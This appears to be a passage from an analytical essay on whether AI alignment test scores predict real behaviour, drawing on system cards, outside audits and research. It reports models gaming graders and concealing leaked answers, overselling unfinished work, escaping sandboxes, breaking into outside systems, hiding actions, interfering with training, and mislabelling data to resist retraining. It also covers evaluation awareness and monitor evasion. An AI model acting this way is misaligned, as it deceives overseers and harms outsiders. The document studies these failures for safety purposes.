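The study also shows that correlations among a few models can be misleading. Among the first nine models, clearing harmless records on R-Judge had a correlation of 0.85 with MMLU, but among 20 models the correlation was only 0.16. Among the first seven, models that were better at clearing harmless records seemed to do worse on AgentHarm (−0.64), but among 18 there was almost no correlation (+0.02). If we pick seven of those 18 at random, we get a correlation of at least 0.5, positive or negative, a quarter of the time. A system card usually charts only a handful of models, so a neat rise in alignment with capability could easily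 be due to chance.

Incompetence can also raise a safety score. Llama-3.1-8B has the best AgentHarm score of the 18 models, 0.89, and the second-lowest GPQA score. AgentHarm counts a failed attempt at something harmful as safe, so the model's high score may partly reflect failed attempts. On InjecAgent, only 116 of the model's 300 outputs were usable. Its resistance to planted instructions is 12% if the unusable outputs count as successful attacks and 74% if they count as safe.

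These results compare models across companies, but a "most aligned" claim usually compares a model with its own predecessors. Among the six developers with at least four models in the larger group, the link between capability and safety was positive for some and negative for others, and averaged close to zero (−0.14 for blackmail and leaks, +0.26 for jailbreaks). Some highly capable models almost never blackmailed or leaked, and others almost always did.

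So capability alone is a poor general explanation for better safety scores, but it could still explain a particular score. The study measured models' knowledge but not their tool use or planning, and it ran each model once per benchmark. The main group included only one Claude model, Claude 3 Haiku, which is now very old.

Anthropic's results are similarly mixed. The less capable Sonnet 5 did worse on alignment than the recent Opus and Mythos models, but Anthropic found Mythos 5, from a more powerful line, only about level with Opus 4.8. Opus 5.5 is better than Opus 5 at coding and reasoning, yet Anthropic found that it gave harmless answers to single harmful requests slightly less often, mainly when the requests concerned illegal substances. These results suggest that greater capability doesn't automatically produce better scores.

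### Is better judgement part of alignment?

Anthropic acknowledges that capability helps. In the Mythos Preview card, it said the improvements were largely genuine progress and attributed them to both changes in training and the more powerful model's "increased capacity for discernment".

There is a good case for counting good judgement as part of alignment. People wouldn't call an assistant well aligned if it kept deleting the wrong files, even if it meant well. A customer wants a model that notices the note, realises that an inspection is serious, and asks before touching anything. Much of what people mean by good conduct is seeing what a situation calls for, so a test that required no judgement would leave out most of what matters to users.

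An improvement due to discernment fully supports the claim that the new model behaves better, provided that it carries over to real work. It is weak evidence that the model has better goals, because discernment would also make a model with bad goals better at detecting when to behave well.

Poor understanding can't explain some of the misbehaviour in the Mythos Preview card. Anthropic examined a session in which an early version was told not to read certain database records because they contained the answer to its task. While debugging something else, the model wrote a search that was too broad, and the answer appeared in the results. Anthropic found nothing suspicious in the model's internal activity when it wrote the search, so this was probably an accident. Once the answer appeared, activity associated with cheating rose sharply. The model submitted the leaked figure and widened the margin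 of error around it so that the answer wouldn't look too good.

A more discerning model might have written a narrower search. But the model didn't need more discernment to admit what it had done, because it already seemed to know that it was doing something wrong. Anthropic found the same in many of the unwanted actions it analysed. Researchers' labels for internal activity are interpretations and could be mistaken, but in this case the model's written reasoning about looking "tight but not implausibly tight" also suggests that it knew.

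To separate the two explanations, a tester could first ask both models about each scenario in a separate conversation, checking whether they understand what the note means and whether the accounts team would mind losing the folder. The tester could then compare the models only on scenarios that both had understood. If the new model's lead disappears, it came from understanding. Otherwise, the new model is more inclined to act on what it understands. This check is imperfect because a model may answer correctly when asked about the note but still overlook it during the task.

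### Training toward what the tests measure

Most simply, a model's score could improve because test scenarios leaked into its training. Anthropic says this didn't happen with Mythos Preview. It says that, apart from its review of behaviour during training, none of its assessments use the same tools, prompts or detailed scenario designs as the training, and many cover behaviour that the training doesn't directly target.

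That is a meaningful safeguard, but a developer can fit a model to a test without training on it. Suppose a developer has ten candidate versions of a model and releases the one with the best audit score. The candidates' true quality varies with a standard deviation of 0.05 points, and the audit's error has the same standard deviation. On average, the released version will score about 0.11 points higher than a typical candidate, but only about half of that lead will be real, and the rest will be luck.

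Running the audit again would remove only some of the luck in a score, because a candidate model that happens to suit these scenarios will do well on them again. If the developer also chooses training methods by their audit results over many generations of models, the models may improve faster on the audit than outside it. The score would then be a less useful sign of good behaviour, because it was useful partly because nobody was selecting for it.

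R-Judge provides an extreme example of what selecting for a number can do. Its headline score, called F1, combines the share of unsafe records that a model catches with the share of its alarms that are correct. If a fraction π of the records are unsafe, a model that answers "unsafe" every time gets

F1 = 2π ÷ (1 + π)

On R-Judge, π is 0.527, so a model that flags every record as unsafe scores 0.690. Wang and colleagues point out that this beats five of the 21 real models, even though all five can tell safe records from unsafe ones to some degree. The model o3-mini correctly clears 97% of harmless records but scores only 0.702. A developer training for a high F1 could therefore nearly match o3-mini's score by teaching its model to flag everything.

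Nobody would release that model, because any second measure would reveal its fault. Other faults are less obvious. In the Sonnet 5 card, Anthropic reported much less sycophancy but slightly more "wet blanket" responses, which discourage or lecture the user excessively. Training against flattery could well have caused both changes. Anthropic caught the increase in wet blanket responses because it measures those too, but a side effect that nobody measures would go unreported.

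Models can also learn to pass a check without meeting the requirement it tests. In one training episode, Mythos Preview had to complete a task without macros, Python or scripts. It used macros, then added a line at the top of its program saying it had not. The line served no purpose except perhaps to fool an automated grader. Anthropic described such cases as rare.

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, thinks something like this has affected Anthropic's published results. In *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, he writes that Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 seemed much less aligned in his own work than he would have expected from their system cards. He attributes the gap partly to his unusual way of using them and partly to Anthropic "overfitting to their metrics and their experience using AIs internally". He thinks these don't fully explain the gap,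 and mentions commercial incentives and other biases as other possible causes.

He also describes how selecting between whole training methods could go wrong. Suppose that training rewards some cheating. The developer sees the cheating in its evaluations, adjusts the training and keeps the method that gives better results. That method may have stopped the cheating, or it may produce a model that still cheats in training but not where the developer would notice, and either model would pass the evaluations. The worst case is a scheming model, which behaves well wherever it might get caught so that it can gain power later, but Greenblatt stresses that other kinds of model would fit the pattern too.

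Greenblatt's suggestion and Anthropic's statement can both be true. The statement rules out reusing test material in training, and the suggestion doesn't depend on such reuse. Anthropic says in the same card that it runs the behavioural audit regularly during training, so it had many chances to select for better scores, intentionally or not. However, Greenblatt is writing about Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, while Anthropic's statement is about Mythos Preview. Overfitting is a plausible suspicion at present, but he offers it as one of several explanations and has no experiment that isolates it.

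Developers should fix the faults that tests reveal. Anthropic changed how it trained Mythos Preview several times because early versions acted recklessly, and said the final model was greatly improved. The better score is deserved only if those changes taught the model to be careful in general, not just in situations like those in the tests.

The comparison with fresh scenarios that can reveal a leak can also reveal fitting to the test, if the developer keeps those scenarios sealed until development is over. If the new model's lead is 0.3 on the scenarios that the developer watched and 0.1 on the sealed ones, about two thirds of the lead came from fitting the test. Someone with different habits should write the sealed set, since two sets by the same people tend to share blind spots. The developer can use the sealed set only once, because its results can then guide work on the next model.

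Charts could also separate the dimensions that training targeted from those it didn't. Real improvement in the model's character should show up on both, though perhaps more strongly on the targeted ones. Relatedly, Greenblatt expects forms of misalignment that are easy to notice and measure to improve fairly quickly, but is more doubtful about those that are hard to check.

There is a hint of this pattern in the UK AISI results. Mythos Preview improved on nearly all of Anthropic's own measures but was more likely than Opus 4.6 to continue another model's sabotage. We would expect this if a developer had been fitting its own tests, but it is only one outside test, on snapshots of models Anthropic was still training. A snapshot of Opus 4.7 that UK AISI tested in the same round never continued the sabotage, so any weakness in Mythos Preview was not common to every new Claude model.

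### Recognising the test

The third possibility is that the new model is better at telling when it's in a test, and behaves better because of it. Counting how often a model mentions tests is the easiest way to look for this, but a model can suspect it's being tested without writing that down.

Anthropic tried to detect these silent suspicions in Mythos Preview. It first removed the sessions that openly mentioned testing or monitoring. It then used an activation verbaliser, a tool that turns a model's internal activity into short descriptions in plain language. Anthropic applied the tool at the point just before each reply, where the model often stores information about what it is going to write. A judge model then looked for signs that Mythos Preview took the situation to be a test.

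In one audit session, the model played a shopping assistant for an illegal online market, and the user asked it to buy weapons-grade uranium. It refused, and its written reasoning was about nuclear proliferation. The tool described its internal state as "safety evaluation context with escalating user manipulation". This doesn't mean that the model would have bought the uranium for a real customer, because a model can recognise a test and still have a good reason to refuse.

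How common the suspicion looks depends on the unit:

| Unit | Share with signs of suspicion |
|---|---|
| One turn by the model in an audit | 7.6%, spoken or silent, plus 9.4% unclear |
| One conversation within an audit session | About 29%, silent |
| A whole audit session | More than half |
| One turn in ordinary internal coding work | About 0.3% |

Anthropic reports the 29% figure in its summary, where it calls the unit a transcript. The figure for whole sessions may be too high, because some sessions end with a debriefing that discusses the test openly. The last row comes from 465 coding sessions with about 2,700 turns, of which only 7 showed any sign. So the model's internal state seems to differ between the audit and everyday work. Anthropic noted that real high-stakes work might cause more false suspicions than routine coding.

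Anthropic thought 29% was low enough, together with its other evidence, for it to understand the model's behaviour reasonably well. It also saw no obvious difference in alignment scores between the scenarios that aroused the most suspicion and the others. This is mildly reassuring, but the first group included threats of shutdown and the discovery of unethical secrets. Those scenarios may be harder, which could hide a benefit from recognising the test.

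For a ranking, it matters more whether Mythos Preview was more suspicious of being tested than the models it beat. Anthropic hadn't applied the new method to any older model. Mythos Preview made about 30% more comments about testing than Opus 4.6, but Anthropic attributed the increase mainly to more refusals and a new way of phrasing them.

The outside testers did compare the models. They took real coding work, reproduced the same tasks with their own testing software, and asked each model which was which. They did this with two versions of the software, and also counted how often each model brought up the possibility of a test unasked:

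| | Mythos Preview | Opus 4.6 | Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct when asked, first version | 78% | 76% | 66% |
| Correct when asked, second version | 74% | 80% | 68% |
| Mentioned a test unasked, ordinary research tasks | 12% | 0% | 16% |
| Mentioned a test unasked, after planted sabotage | 2.2% | 0.5% | 3.9% |

Mythos Preview was slightly better than Opus 4.6 at spotting the first version and worse at spotting the second. A large improvement in recognising tests is therefore unlikely to explain its lead over Opus 4.6, though it might explain some of its lead over Sonnet 4.6. However, recognising a test when asked is different from thinking of the possibility unprompted, and Mythos Preview did bring it up more often than Opus 4.6. Sonnet 4.6 mentioned tests most often but was the worst at identifying them, so these comments reveal little about how well a model can recognise a test.

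This ability may be quite new. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), which covers models up to a preview of Opus 4.5, reports that all of them did little better than chance at telling real coding work from copies. Yet when asked, Sonnet 4.5 and the Opus 4.5 preview could tell the institute's sabotage tests from real use. They apparently recognized the tests from the content of the scenarios rather than from the testing software. UK AISI has since changed its methods, which may account for some of the rise to 78%.

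Differences in test recognition also complicate comparisons between companies. On Petri, Claude models showed more signs of recognising the test than other developers' models did. If recognition improves behaviour, it could explain part of Claude's good results there.

### What happens when testers suppress the suspicion?

Researchers can try to reduce the suspicion as well as measure it. Anthropic did this for Opus 4.6 and later used the same general method on an early version of Mythos Preview.

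Anthropic started with pairs of similar texts. In one text of each pair, an agent realises it is being tested, and in the other it doesn't. Anthropic recorded the model's internal activity on both texts and subtracted one recording from the other to get a direction that roughly represents "this is a test". During the audit, Anthropic pushed the model's activity away from that direction. It did the same with two related directions, one for being monitored and one for behaving differently when observed. As a control, it also pushed along directions unrelated to alignment, such as the difference between a train arriving and a train leaving.

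Turning down each of the three directions made the model mention tests less and misbehave moderately more. Most of the increase was in cooperation with misuse, with smaller increases in following harmful system prompts and deceiving users. No session scored above 4 out of 10 for deception. Power-seeking and self-preservation hardly changed. Anthropic says these effects were similar to those in previous models.

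Recognising the test probably did improve the score a little. But even with its suspicion of being tested suppressed, the early Mythos Preview misbehaved less than Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 did without suppression. Suppression would probably have made the older models look worse too, so the comparison put Mythos Preview at a disadvantage. This is some of the best evidence in the system card for a real improvement. It comes from an early version and a slightly different set of scenarios, so it doesn't show exactly how much of the final model's lead would remain under suppression.

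The increase in misuse also has a more innocent possible explanation. Suspecting a test and suspecting a malicious user both involve thinking that something isn't right. If the two suspicions share some internal activity, reducing the first would also make the model more trusting of malicious users. It would then help them more often, even if suspecting a test had never made it behave better.

### How much should a good result count?

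A small calculation shows what suppression adds. Suppose a new model has a lower misbehaviour score than the old one, and we begin with even odds between two explanations, better alignment and better test recognition. Suppose also that a drop like this has a probability of 0.8 if the model is better aligned and 0.6 if it is only better at recognising tests. (All these numbers are invented.) Bayes' rule gives

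P(better aligned) = (0.5 × 0.8) ÷ (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.6) = 57%

The better score barely moves us from 50%, because both explanations predicted it. Now a tester suppresses the model's awareness of the test and runs the audit again, and the result is still good. Let the probability of that be 0.7 if the model is better aligned and 0.2 if it had been relying on recognition:

P(better aligned) = (0.57 × 0.7) ÷ (0.57 × 0.7 + 0.43 × 0.2) = 82%

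A bad result would have lowered the figure to 33%. The second experiment is far more informative than the first because the two explanations predict different results for it.

The conclusion depends almost entirely on the 0.2, which is based on the assumption that suppression usually works and so would usually expose a model relying on recognition. If such a model would still pass half the time, a good result raises our estimate only to 65%. If it would pass as often as an aligned model, our estimate stays at 57%.

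Several things suggest that suppression is incomplete. Anthropic's directions come from texts that contrast recognising a test with not recognising it, and a model might represent its suspicions differently in the middle of a long job. When Anthropic built a detector from similar contrasts, its readings agreed only weakly with the activation verbaliser's, so at least one of the two methods misses a lot. Anthropic also used about the greatest suppression strength that kept the model's output coherent, and that may not be enough to remove a strong suspicion.

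Checking that suppression has worked is also difficult. Anthropic reports that the model mentioned tests less, but most of the awareness Anthropic had found in the audit never appeared in the model's output. A model might also behave well without suspecting a test. If training rewarded caution whenever a fictional company and a suspicious note appeared together, the model could respond to that combination directly, without any suspicion to suppress.

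Testers can also make the test more realistic, so that the model has fewer clues that it is being tested. Anthropic did this by adding a filter to remove its investigator's unrealistic messages, and misaligned behaviour rose slightly as signs of test awareness fell. Realism also has a limit, because a tester can't give a model a real chance to do serious damage.

The problem has become more pressing since April. Anthropic found that Sonnet 5 mentioned tests significantly more than earlier models. It also improved on most alignment measures, and recognizing tests and being better aligned could each explain part of that improvement. Anthropic's August risk report listed limitations of its case, including the possibility that evaluation awareness is more common than the company believes. By November, the 5.2 models were voicing suspicion more than any other recent Claude model. Help Net Security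 reports that Anthropic also relies on monitoring during training, reviews of internal transcripts, outside testing and research on the models' internals. Each has gaps, but a model would have to get past all of them to look better than it is.

Unchanged scores need the same care as better ones. GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra, so if recognising a test makes it behave even slightly better, its similar scores could hide a small decline in alignment. Mowshowitz goes further and argues that, unless OpenAI changes course, we should assume future Astra models always know when they're being tested. The evidence doesn't show that they always will, but OpenAI also found that GPT-6.2 Astra was better than its predecessor, in some tests, at evading monitors that read its written reasoning. Testers often rely on that reasoning to find out what a model suspects.

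## Do test rankings agree with behaviour in real use?

We can check test scores against how models behave in ordinary work. If the model with the better score also misbehaves less at work, then whatever raised its score carries over to the jobs people give it. To find out, we would need to monitor the same versions that took the test while they do similar work. We would also need to know how many chances each model had to misbehave, and the monitoring would have to be equally good at catching misbehaviour in both models.

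A raw count of incidents can't rank models. Suppose a company records 10 incidents with an old model and 30 with a new one. If the old model did 1 million tasks and the new one did 5 million, the rates are 10 and 6 per million, so the new model looks better. But suppose monitoring catches 80% of the old model's incidents and only 40% of the new one's, because the new model's explanations are more convincing. Then the true rates are 12.5 and 15 per million, and the old model looks better. If staff also gave the new model harder tasks, nobody can tell from these numbers which model would do better on the same work.

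### OpenAI's forecasts for ChatGPT

OpenAI has come close to meeting these conditions for chat. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues took real ChatGPT conversations with one model, cut each off after a message from the user, and had the next model write the reply. The same AI graders counted misbehaviour in those replies and later in real conversations with the next model. The study used about 1.3 million conversations from four GPT-5-series models, dating from August 2025 to March 2026.

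The researchers compared this replay method with Challenging Prompts, a test that OpenAI reports in its system cards and that consists of real prompts that made earlier models misbehave. They used each method to predict whether the new model would produce each kind of disallowed content, such as sexual material, more or less often than the old one. In 13 cases, the rate in real use rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5. Challenging Prompts got the direction right in 7 of these cases, and the replays did in 12.

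Guessing would get six or seven right. With so few cases, the 95% interval for the test's accuracy is about 25% to 81%, and even the replays' advantage is not quite statistically significant on an ordinary paired test. But if the cases were independent, a test that was right 90% of the time would do this badly only about once in 1,000 tries. One likely reason for the poor result is that the prompts come from older models' failures, so they mainly test whether a new model still fails in the same ways.

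The comparison covers only disallowed content, so it isn't direct evidence against alignment audits. The replays were broader. For GPT-5.4, the researchers forecast the rates of 20 kinds of misbehaviour, including deceiving users about tools, and finalised the forecasts before looking at the real figures. OpenAI's summary, *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), reports that the typical forecast across the releases was off by a factor of 1.5.

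The least accurate forecast for GPT-5.4 was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator and presents this as a search. The forecast rate was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the real rate was 35.2. Williams and colleagues think the forecast was wrong mainly because the replay software didn't match the live product closely enough.

Overall, the replays predicted how often GPT-5.4 would misbehave about as well as a forecast that assumed no change from the previous model. The replays were closer to the actual rate for 11 of the 20 behaviours. Rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5 for 11 behaviours, and the replays were closer for 8 of these, but the no-change forecast was bound to be off by at least that factor on all 11.

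The main study left out business customers, software built on OpenAI's models, and Codex, so it provides little evidence about agents. OpenAI studied agents separately by replaying 120,000 of its employees' coding-agent sessions, using another model to imitate the tools. The replays suggested that GPT-5.5 would be more misaligned than GPT-5.4 in most categories. As a check, OpenAI also replayed GPT-5.4's own sessions with GPT-5.4 and found roughly the same rates of misalignment as in real use. This is good evidence that the imitation is realistic, but it doesn't show whether the forecast for GPT-5.5 came true.

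OpenAI also says the method can't be expected to measure behaviour that occurs in fewer than 1 in 200,000 messages. Some of the worst things agents do are rarer than that.

### What the tests of Mythos Preview missed

Anthropic found that all the versions of Mythos Preview it had used looked safer than Opus 4.6 on every test of propensity, but it still counted a few dozen significant incidents in internal use. An early version was asked to stop one evaluation job and shut down similar jobs belonging to every user, despite warnings to be careful. Another put internal technical material on a public website against the user's wishes. Others searched for login details they hadn't been given, and a few tried to hide what they had done. Anthropic is fairly confident that the models were trying to finish their tasks and had no separate hidden goal.

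This doesn't prove the ranking wrong. The count covers only Mythos Preview, which staff gave wider permissions than earlier models and checked on less often. Opus 4.6 might have caused more trouble in the same jobs, or it might have been unable to cause as much. But Anthropic clearly didn't learn from the tests how serious the failures could be. The company says it didn't know the level of risk when it first let staff use early versions of Mythos Preview.

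The company had tried to find this out in a 24-hour test before using the model more widely internally. Besides running the automated audit, the testers replayed a week of real requests that staff had made to coding agents, much as OpenAI does. Security specialists also tried to get the model to steal its own weights (the numbers that make up the model) or the company's most important security keys, but it refused.

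The testers found that the model sometimes made up steps and claimed to have completed them, and that it was better than its predecessor at finishing a hidden side task without a monitor detecting it. They still recommended going ahead, and the most concerning behaviour emerged only after the model went into wider internal use on 24 February.

Anthropic points to the rarity of the worst behaviour, the difficulty of imitating long sessions and the short deadline. It also says that restricting the model to a few testers limited the damage it could do, but also kept it away from the variety of work in which the problems later appeared.

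Attempts to get around restrictions were rare, and some other behaviour was even rarer. Transfers of confidential information to pages that outsiders could reach appeared in fewer than 1 in 500,000 completions, and clear cover-ups in fewer than one in a million coding transcripts. At one in a million, testers would need about 3 million transcripts for a 95% chance of seeing at least one cover-up. A small group running a 24-hour test will not reach that chance unless the test makes cover-ups much more tempting than they usually are.

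Anthropic responds that its changes to the training made the released version much better. Nearly all the incidents, including all of the most severe, involved earlier versions. Monitoring found no clear cover-up by the final version, and outside partners in a small pilot reported no serious incidents. Staff complained most often that the final version kept going when it should have waited for a person, which is a milder form of the same fault.

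The improvement is plausible, but judging it properly also requires knowing how much work each version did. Suppose the earlier versions had 36 incidents. If the final version did a quarter as much work as they did, we would expect 9 incidents at the old rate, and the probability of seeing one or none would be about 1 in 800. If it did only a tenth as much, we would expect 3.6, and the probability of one or none would be about 13%.

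### Overselling work that is hard to check

Some misbehaviour is common enough for a single user to notice. In April 2026, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research reported that when he gave Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 large, difficult tasks, they often skipped the harder parts, played down problems and said they had finished. In one case he asked Opus 4.5 to change how a program handled several jobs at once. The model wrote new versions of most of the functions but left the program using the old ones, so the existing checks passed without testing the new code. In its report, the model implied that it had kept the old versions for compatibility. When he asked directly whether it had made the change, it said no.

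This seems to conflict with some published scores. In the Mythos Preview card, Anthropic found that Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.6 and Mythos Preview all got nearly perfect marks for honesty on more than 100 coding tasks. But that test measures whether a model bases its claims on what its tools returned or makes results up, so a report can pass even if it buries the fact that the main job isn't done. The tasks may also be easier to check than Greenblatt's.

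Greenblatt gives several caveats. He often leaves agents to work alone for a long time at the limit of their ability, and he expects people who work closely with a model on ordinary programming to see far less of this behaviour. He can't always tell whether a model was hiding a failure or hadn't understood the task. He also saw much more cheating from Opus 4.6 than from Opus 4.5, but he switched to tasks where cheating is more likely at about the time Opus 4.6 came out. His account therefore supports the claim that both models behave worse than their system cards suggest more strongly than it supports any ranking of the two by alignment.

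He also argues that rankings could mislead because people give more capable models harder work, and in his experience models misbehave most on work that is hard for them. A fixed test gets easier for each new model, so newer models could score better even if users, who give them harder jobs, see as much misbehaviour as before.

Greenblatt gave about a 70% chance that these problems would be greatly reduced within a year, and about a 45% chance that they would be virtually gone, on tasks as demanding for future models as his were for Opus 4.6. He thinks similar behaviour will very likely persist on the work that is hardest to check, where even experts disagree about what is good. Using only public documents, he guessed that Mythos Preview behaved somewhat, but not hugely, better than its predecessors.

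One reader replied with similar cases from AI Village, a public project in which AI agents work on open-ended tasks. Agents there had marked hacking exercises as complete without solving them. Among newer models, Mythos 5.1 made fewer false claims to have finished in its developer's own assessment, but the GPT-6.2 models more often failed to mention known obstacles in theirs. These assessments don't show whether someone working as Greenblatt does would notice a change.

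### When a test reached the real internet

In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its models had broken into outside systems. The models were Opus 4.7, Mythos 5, an internal research model and an early version of Opus 4.6. All four were doing hacking exercises built by the same outside partner. Their instructions stated that they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had given them access.

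These incidents differ from ordinary use because the exercises called for hacking and the models ran without the safeguards that Anthropic puts on its products. But the harm was real, so the incidents provide evidence that a sealed test can't.

Anthropic was most concerned about Mythos 5, which published malicious software that 15 outside systems installed. The model then used login details from one of those systems to get into a security company's database. It repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation. When Anthropic replayed parts of the session with stronger hints that the systems were real, the model mostly carried on, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

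The other models failed in different ways. Opus 4.7 recognised that the company it had found was real but assumed it was part of the exercise. In replays, it took some action against the company 69% of the time. A notice forbidding access reduced that to 23%, and a clear instruction from the operator reduced it to zero. The research model stopped when it realised that its target was real, but in most replays it continued. The early Opus 4.6 had tried to abandon an impossible task, but faulty test software prevented this.

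Anthropic concluded that the incidents involved recklessness and "biased reasoning", in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way justifies continuing. It had described milder forms of both in earlier system cards and didn't consider the incidents a new kind of misalignment. It found no coordination between models, no goals beyond the task and no attempts to hide evidence. But it withdrew its July view that the incidents were closer to operational failures, because that view had relied too heavily on the models' stated beliefs.

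Anthropic had not seen misalignment this severe in its tests before release. It had never tried a hacking exercise that had no permitted solution and mixed signs of reality with signs of simulation. But there had been a faint signal for Mythos 5. Anthropic had trained two versions, only one of them with exercises that reward a model for giving up when a task is impossible. The version trained without them did slightly worse on alignment tests, but the gap was within the usual variation between training runs, and staff found that version much more usable. Anthropic released it and now thinks that leaving out the exercises was a mistake. The tests may therefore have ranked the two versions correctly, even though the gap was too small to trust.

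A specific test can reveal a larger gap between models than a general one. After the incidents, Anthropic built 12 scenarios to bring out biased reasoning and scored the models from 1 to 10, where lower is better. Mythos Preview averaged about 2.4 and Mythos 5 about 4, although Mythos 5 had been only slightly behind in the general assessment in June.

Anthropic also recreated parts of the incidents in simulation. The first column here shows how often each model did something severely harmful in a hacking exercise, and the second shows how often it tried to break out of a sandbox during other technical work:

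| Model | Severe harm in hacking exercise | Attempted sandbox escape |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
| Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
| Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

Opus 5 did better than Mythos 5 in both columns, as the July audit would suggest. In June, Anthropic called Sonnet 5 less aligned than the recent Opus and Mythos models, but it did the least severe harm here. That could partly be because it is a weaker model. Opus 4.6 did better than Opus 5 in the hacking exercise and much worse in the sandbox, so their ranking depends on the kind of work.

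The hacking exercise also recreates Mythos 5's failure, which puts that model at a disadvantage, as replaying one model's bad sessions does. Anthropic doubts that these tests rank the models precisely. Whenever Opus 5 or Mythos 5.1 did something severely harmful, its output had described the situation as fake, which was true this time.

The incidents also show that a monitor can work better on one model than on another. Anthropic ran one of its monitors on the old sessions, and it flagged about half of Opus 4.7's actions during the attack but only about 1% of Mythos 5's, because Mythos 5's written reasoning led the monitor to treat nothing as real. With that reasoning removed, the monitor flagged about 50% of Mythos 5's actions. A ranking based on the original flags would have made Mythos 5 look far safer than Opus 4.7.

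### Misbehaviour in new simulated workplaces

Researchers can also look for failures before they happen at work. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, a study done through Anthropic's fellowship programme, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) invented workplaces and searched for situations that brought out serious misbehaviour. They used Petri to run three of these situations 20 times per model, with GPT-5.5 as the judge.

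In the first scenario, an AI research agent has objected to a training run that its team has approved. In the second, a founder who is closing his company wants help hiding from the investors a payment to himself. In the third, an assistant believes its company has published a false safety result. In a separate experiment, models had to label transcripts in which Claude had refused an instruction on ethical grounds. The models were told the correct label would be used to train such refusals away.

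The first three columns here give the number of runs out of 20, and the last gives the share of 90 labels that were wrong:

| Model | Interfered with training run (secretly) | Tampered with records | Leaked confidential material | Wrong label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | – | – | – | 86% |
| Opus 4.8 | 5 (0) | 1 | 0 | 74% |
| Opus 4.7 | 2 (0) | 3 | 3 | 83% |
| Opus 4.6 | 13 (0) | 8 | 1 | 62% |
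| Opus 4.5 | 8 (0) | 2 | 0 | – |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 11 (0) | 0 | 1 | 82% |
| GPT-5.5 | 7 (0) | 13 | 0 | 11% |
| GPT-5.4 | 5 (0) | 17 | 1 | – |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 19 (11) | 6 | 1 | 1% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 8 (0) | 0 | 0 | – |
| Gemini 3 Flash | – | 13 | 1 | – |
| Grok 4.3 | 3 (0) | 19 | 0 | – |
| DeepSeek V4 | 8 (0) | 20 | 1 | 12% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 11 (1) | 17 | 0 | 14% |

The models' ranking changes from column to column. Grok 4.3 rarely interfered with the training run but tampered with the records almost every time. Opus 4.7 interfered least but leaked most often. Mythos Preview gave more wrong labels than Opus 4.6, although it had done better on nearly everything Anthropic measured in April. Mythos Preview's error rate fell to 17% when the researchers reversed which label would lead to training against the refusals, so it was apparently choosing labels to protect them.

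Lynch and colleagues warn that 20 runs are enough to show that a behaviour recurs in a model but too few to rank models by how often it occurs. A model with no failures in 20 runs could still fail about 16% of the time. They also adjusted the scenarios while testing particular models, and their labelling experiment used refusals that Claude models may be especially likely to defend. They want future studies to use fixed, shared scenarios that favour no developer. We can't infer from these rates how often the same behaviour occurs in offices until someone compares such scenarios with records of real work.

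### Which behaviours have tests predicted?

The best evidence that tests can predict behaviour in real use comes from fairly common misbehaviour in chat. Replaying real conversations usually showed whether a kind of disallowed content would become much more or less common, while OpenAI's hand-picked prompts predicted this about as well as guessing.

Tests of agents have been better at identifying a type of fault than at predicting how severe it will be. Mythos Preview was getting around restrictions during training, which concerned Anthropic, but the company couldn't tell how this behaviour would carry over to real work. Anthropic had also seen milder forms of recklessness and biased reasoning before it discovered the break-ins.

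There is much less evidence on whether tests rank agents correctly. Opus 5 beat Mythos 5 on the July audit and tried to escape the simulated sandbox a quarter as often, yet Anthropic found similar rates of attempted bypasses when it monitored the two models' internal use. These results are compatible because every sandbox scenario puts an obstacle in the model's way, while most real jobs don't. A customer whose jobs rarely run into such obstacles might never notice a difference between the two models.

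Greenblatt's account of overselling gives good reason to doubt high honesty scores on difficult work, but nobody has counted how often different models oversell on the same hard jobs. On severe harm to outsiders, the September assessment covers seven runs by four models, which is far too few to rank them.

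## Is the most aligned model also the least risky?

A model could behave better than its predecessors, in tests and in real use, and still do more harm than any of them. In the April system card for Mythos Preview, Anthropic called it the best-aligned model the company had released, "by a significant margin", but also said that it "likely poses the greatest alignment-related risk" of any of them.

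### The careful guide on the harder climb

To explain how both can be true, Anthropic compares the model to a mountain guide. An experienced guide may be more careful than a novice and still put clients in greater danger, because people hire experienced guides for harder climbs and these guides have the skill to take clients to the most remote and dangerous parts. The added danger can outweigh the extra care.

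Anthropic gives three reasons why more capable models are in a similar position. One is that their failures can do more harm. Opus 4.6 turned known flaws in the Firefox browser into working attacks only twice in several hundred attempts, whereas Mythos Preview did so reliably. In outside testing, Mythos Preview completed a simulated attack on a company network that would take an expert more than ten hours. A model without those skills can't do that kind of damage, however badly it behaves. When a simulated user told an early version of Mythos Preview to break out of a sandbox, which a weaker model probably couldn't have done, it got out and then posted details of its method on public websites without being asked.

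More capable models are also harder to supervise. They often use complex tools in ways that an ordinary user wouldn't expect, so someone checking quickly is less likely to notice a problem. Because they can do more without help, people also tend to give them wider permissions and check on them less. Anthropic did this with Mythos Preview as it came to rely on the model.

A company can reduce some of this risk by giving a new model only the old model's jobs and permissions, much as a climber can hire the experienced guide for an easy route. The company then doesn't have to trust the new model with more than it trusted the old one, which also limits the damage the new model's skill can do. This helps less with supervision, because the model may still do an easy job in a way that its user can't follow.

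### Fewer failures, more harm

Rarer misbehaviour can still mean more harm per task if each incident is worse. The total also depends on how many tasks the model does:

expected harm = number of tasks × misbehaviour rate × average harm per incident

Here it is with invented figures for an old and a new model:

| | Tasks | Misbehaviour rate | Incidents | Harm per incident | Total harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
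| Old model | 1 million | 0.01% | 100 | 1 unit | 100 units |
| New model | 5 million | 0.004% | 200 | 3 units | 600 units |

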